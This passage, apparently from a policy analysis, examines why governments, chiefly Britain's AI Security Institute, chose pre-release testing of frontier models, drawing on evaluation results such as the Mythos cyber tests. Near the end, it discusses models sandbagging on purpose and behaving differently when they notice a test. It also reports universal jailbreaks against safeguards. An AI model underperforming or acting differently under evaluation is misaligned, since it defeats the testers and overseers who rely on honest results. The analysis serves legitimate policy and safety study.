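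The resulting agreement requires little of the companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points: internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to oversee those controls, assessment by outside parties, and an independent board-level committee to review progress. The one-page text sets no penalties or timetable. Trump described the agreement as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), published by Axios, summarized the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

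Industry action, one of Carpenter's requirements, is well documented here, because several people familiar with the drafting gave two news organisations the same account. A shift in policy is harder to establish. Trump already opposed federal legislation, and Johnson told reporters that technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. The accord gave this position a form that the companies liked, but it probably did not create it. Whether the accord serves the public interest is disputed. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the free-market Cato Institute, calls the framework in many ways a positive step, while critics want legal liability. The industry was not united either. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed the accord, but neither company signed it.

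The accord also casts some doubt on the idea that developers champion government testing. On Duball's account, the industry leader who drafted its terms chose outside scrutiny by third parties and a committee of the company's own board, and did not include government testers. This suggests that the companies mainly want freedom from binding rules and will accept state testing when it helps secure that freedom. OpenAI's June 2026 plan supports this reading, since it would have required CAISI to evaluate models before release without letting it block one. Institutional fit alone gives no reason to expect a company to propose that combination.

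Both documents came long after the agencies had taken up testing, so they can help explain why testing has stayed voluntary, but not why the agencies chose it. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies said they intended their promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Three years later there was still no such federal law, and the companies were signing a new set of promises.

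In Britain, developers may now influence whether the agency gets legal powers without lobbying. Reynolds, the business secretary, fears that Britain would lose access to models if the law required developers to submit them. Developers don't have to threaten anything to cause this fear, because they are able to withhold their next model. This would not count as capture under Carpenter's definition, which requires industry to act, but the effect on policy is similar.

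## The merits of testing as the rival explanation

Governments may have chosen testing simply because it was the best way to learn what they needed to know. When Michelle Donelan introduced the British institute in November 2023, she called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and admitted that the speed of progress had been a surprise. Ministers had to decide how worried to be about models that few people outside the companies understood. If officials could test the models themselves, they would not have to rely on the companies' assurances or the critics' fears.

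On this account, the agencies' lack of legal powers made little difference to their choice, because a regulator with full powers would have wanted the same answers. The developers' support also made little difference, since companies liking a method doesn't make it worse. But merit can explain the choice only if testing reveals more about AI than other methods do, and if officials had some reason to think so in 2023.

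### The official reasons of 2023

The institute's founding paper, attached to Donelan's letter *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) to a Lords committee, gave two reasons for outside testing. Developers had no common standard, and only governments hold the secret knowledge involved. Testers need that knowledge because they can't tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon unless they know which steps defeat most people who try. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models, mostly inside the companies that made them, and that nobody outside could verify the results.

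These reasons do more to explain who should test models than why anyone should. The lack of a common standard is a reason for someone independent to check the companies' results, but a private auditor could do that. Secret knowledge is a reason for the state to run some of the tests itself. Both arguments assume that testing is the way to learn about a model, and the department doesn't seem to have published a comparison of testing with other methods.

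The department acknowledged that evaluations might not reveal everything a model could do, might not show that safeguards worked, and might face "fundamental limitations" in assessing risk. It therefore made better evaluation one of the institute's research topics. Officials knowingly relied on a young method in the hope that it would improve.

### What two years of testing found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the fullest account of the results, based on tests of more than 30 models over two years. Testers normally had each model attempt every task ten times and recorded how often it succeeded. They compared the scores with those of human experts, or sorted the tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them.

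Models' cyber skills improved quickly. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of the tasks suited to an apprentice with one to three years' experience, and two years later they completed about half. In 2025 a model completed some expert tasks for the first time, the kind that usually take a person more than ten years to learn. The institute also estimated how long each task would take a human expert. By this measure, the length of the tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months.

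The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. Experts with doctorates scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first outscored the biologists in 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than the biologists.

A model that answers questions well may not help someone in a laboratory, so the institute also ran trials with people. Non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. Comparing odds can make a difference in success rates look larger than it is. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that a little over half of the AI group did, which would still be a large effect.

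The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it attacked, but some safeguards had become much harder to break. One of its experts needed ten minutes and a publicly known trick to get a leading model to answer requests about biological misuse. A model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new method. This comparison covers only two models in one of the best-defended areas, and the institute found that safeguards on other models, and against other kinds of request, were still easy to break.

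Developers have acted on this work. The institute's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that joint testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered dozens of weaknesses in their biological safeguards and led to concrete fixes. OpenAI also repaired a dozen or more flaws that the institute had found in GPT-5 before releasing it. The developers had presumably looked for such flaws already, so the institute was probably finding things they had missed. But several companies had also added new layers of monitoring and training, so the institute doesn't deserve all the credit for the stronger safeguards.

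Ministers could have read each company's own results without running any tests, but the scores would not have been comparable across companies, because each company chooses its own tasks and conditions. The trend over two years depends on one body putting the same questions to every company's models, which the department had asked for in 2023. The public gets less from this than ministers do, because the institute left out the names of the models and companies.

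### Claude Mythos and the letter to business

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and made alarming statements about its ability to attack computer systems. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the government checked those statements. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

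The institute then tested Mythos on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

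The institute's simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. So the institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

On 15 April the technology secretary and the security minister wrote to British businesses about the result. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told company boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, obtain a basic government security certificate and sign up for official warnings of attacks. By May the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were assessing the risk and planning briefings for banks, insurers and exchanges, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

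Yet the result changed the urgency of the government's advice more than its content. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the steps against AI attacks were the same ones the government already recommended against ordinary attacks. Ministers could have sent much the same letter after reading Anthropic's announcement, but the test gave them a reason to believe the announcement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics argued Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. A minister who relied only on the company could not have answered them.

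The findings also lost some precision when ministers presented them to the public. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months. The institute's February estimate was 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, and it concerned only the length of cyber tasks. Doubling every 4.7 months gives nearly sixfold growth in a year, compared with eightfold for every four months. The ministers may have had a newer figure, since the institute later said that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had well exceeded the February trend.

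### Why a test can mislead

The best-known criticism came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which argued in 2024 that tests of a model in isolation reveal little about the harm it will cause in use, and that developers can game them. The same model may power a homework helper, a companion chatbot and a bank's customer service, and the harm depends on who uses each product and what the company has built around the model.

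Some of the British AI Security Institute's own findings support this. It found that larger models were better at changing people's political views in conversation, which looks like a danger to elections. But when it compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet, both groups became better informed by almost the same amount. The institute noted that other studies had found otherwise, so the question is still open. It had to study people using chatbots to address the question, because testing the models alone would have shown only the worrying result.

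But some dangers depend less on context. If a model can take over a company's network by itself, an attacker doesn't need a product built around it. Testing is therefore most informative about the national security risks that ministers cared about most in 2023, and much less informative about the everyday harms that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted them to take seriously.

Developers or models could also game the tests. A developer could train a model on a test's questions, so testers keep the questions private and ask companies not to log them. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The British institute confirmed that models can do this when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models reasoning about sandbagging unprompted and found none, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and behaved differently. The search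 relied on the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed plans that did not appear there.

Even with an honest model and an honest company, a failed test shows only that these testers, with this much time and money, did not get the model to do the task, whereas a success shows that the model can do it, at least under the conditions of the test. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in twenty, and each attempt is independent. It will fail all ten of a tester's attempts about 60% of the time, but an attacker who makes a hundred attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

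Test results also depend on how much effort testers put in. In one experiment, the institute spent two weeks improving the software around a leading model, including its instructions and tools, without changing the model itself. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. An outsider who spent longer might have raised it further.

Reassuring test results can quickly go out of date, as Cooling Tower shows. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos solved it in three of ten attempts, a month after the model had failed it. Anyone who concluded in April that Mythos was no threat to industrial systems would have been wrong by mid-May.

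The defence of testing is that governments have mostly acted on tests that found a dangerous capability or a flaw. Ministers wrote to businesses because a model had completed an attack, and OpenAI repaired flaws that testers had exploited. A low score would be dangerous if officials took it as proof that a model was safe, but the institute has refused from the start to certify models as safe.

The AI Security Institute made most of these points itself. Near the end of its first year, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone and called the science too young to certify a system as safe. It also explained that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The deepest tests, in which experts attack the model and volunteers may try to use it, can take several weeks, and a company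 about to launch may not wait that long.

The institute also said it needed a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on particular tasks. In December 2025 it still often lacked access to fine-tuning, and it warned that it might be underestimating what models could do. A government that cared only about the quality of the information would have pushed hard to fill that gap, with a law if necessary. British ministers preferred to keep the companies' cooperation. The merits of testing may therefore explain why ministers wanted tests, but not why they accepted weaker tests than their own experts had asked for.

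Testing has costs too, as the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* on its agents' attacks on real people made plain.

### What officials could have known when they chose

These results cannot explain why governments adopted testing, because none of them existed in 2023. British officials made testing central to the AI Safety Institute three months before it reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing.

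Officials may still have chosen testing because they expected it to work. The strength of this explanation depends on how good their grounds were, and they had a few. ARC Evals had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before wider release, so outsiders evidently could do such work. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., May 2023) had explained which dangers to test for and why. Security experts had been attacking their clients' computer systems for decades to find weaknesses.

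Testing also appealed to officials for the simpler reason that the most direct way to learn whether a model can do something is to ask it to. They could see this without a long record of success. The method's main weakness is that a failed attempt proves little, but a successful one still shows that the model can do the task. I think this is why the merits account seems so natural, and why few people in 2023 asked anyone to defend it.

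The department's own evidence, though, showed that other methods were better tried. It noted that several of the alternatives in its founding paper, which included public reports of harm and company disclosure to safety bodies, had well-established parallels in cyber security, nuclear power and food safety. If officials had chosen by track record, they would have started with those methods.

### Testing against other ways of finding out

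Whether testing was the best method depends on what officials wanted to know.

| What officials might want to know | What testing reveals | Best other source |
|---|---|---|
| Can an unreleased model help someone attack a network or make a weapon? | A good deal, especially when the model succeeds | The developer's own tests, which outsiders cannot check |
| Will a model's safeguards hold? | Which attacks get through | Reports of misuse after release |
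| How do people use AI, and does it harm them? | Very little | Surveys, usage data and reports of harm |
| What are developers building, and how fast? | Little until a model is ready to test | Developers' internal records and staff |

The British institute has itself used other methods for the third kind of question. It surveyed 2,028 people in Britain and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, a figure that no test of a model could have produced.

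Testing is the strongest choice only in the top two rows. Those rows match the institute's mission, because a government that wants to avoid surprise needs to know about a model before the public has it. So if the mission came first, the merits of testing explain the choice of method fairly well. The mission came from growing worry about extreme risks in the spring of 2023. But ministers published the mission and the method together, and they could have worded one to suit the other.

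Comparing testing with relying on the companies' own results separates merit from institutional fit as explanations. An agency without powers could have asked developers to send it their test results, which would have cost less than building a laboratory and covered more models. Companies would probably have agreed to this more readily than to handing over an unreleased model. In terms of institutional fit, testing was therefore no better than asking for results, and may have been worse. Its advantage was on merit, since officials could not have verified what the companies sent.

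The bottom row supports the institutional fit explanation instead. An agency without legal powers could not count on getting developers' internal records, so if officials passed over those records, the lack of powers explains the choice better than any judgement that testing was more informative.

### Why testing lasted

By 2026 officials were using three years of results instead of relying on expectations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge the institute highly effective, citing the weaknesses it found before release and the safety non-profits abroad that have adopted its testing tools. They also think its success partly explains why ten other countries set up similar bodies.

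The institute has also replaced tests that stopped being informative. It began its cyber testing by asking a chatbot questions, then moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and later to simulated networks. After Mythos, it wrote that networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it promised harder networks. Building Zero Energy, the better-protected range it later used to test GPT-6 Astra, must have been more work than rerunning the old tests, which suggests that the institute cared about what it learned from testing.

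The institute's findings now reach the Prime Minister. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could build itself without human control. He had asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him. In the letter, the institute repeated the eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks, put the February figure at under five months, and said the strongest models since then were improving faster still, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

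*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's announcement of the same day, also recorded that the Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Testing will get only part of that, and ministers had other reasons to spend the money, including a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that they suspected AI tools had enabled. Still, the government evidently values what its testers tell it, since it shared their briefing with the public.

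Testing can be useful to ministers for reasons other than its merits. The Prime Minister offered the institute's expertise to other countries and promised to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Testing gives Britain a prominence in AI policy that its own companies could not, and ministers might want to keep that prestige even if the results became less informative. Neither institutional fit nor developer influence predicts this reason to keep testing.

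Burnham's warning also depended on facts that tests of finished models cannot supply. To learn whether AI is starting to build itself, officials have to know how developers work internally. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, describes agents that already write code and run experiments for their developers. It warns that such work could speed up progress beyond the ability to measure what models can do. Burnham had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research, and he wanted developers to be open about what they know and quick to report incidents. The government, which had put testing first three years earlier, was now seeking these facts through disclosure.
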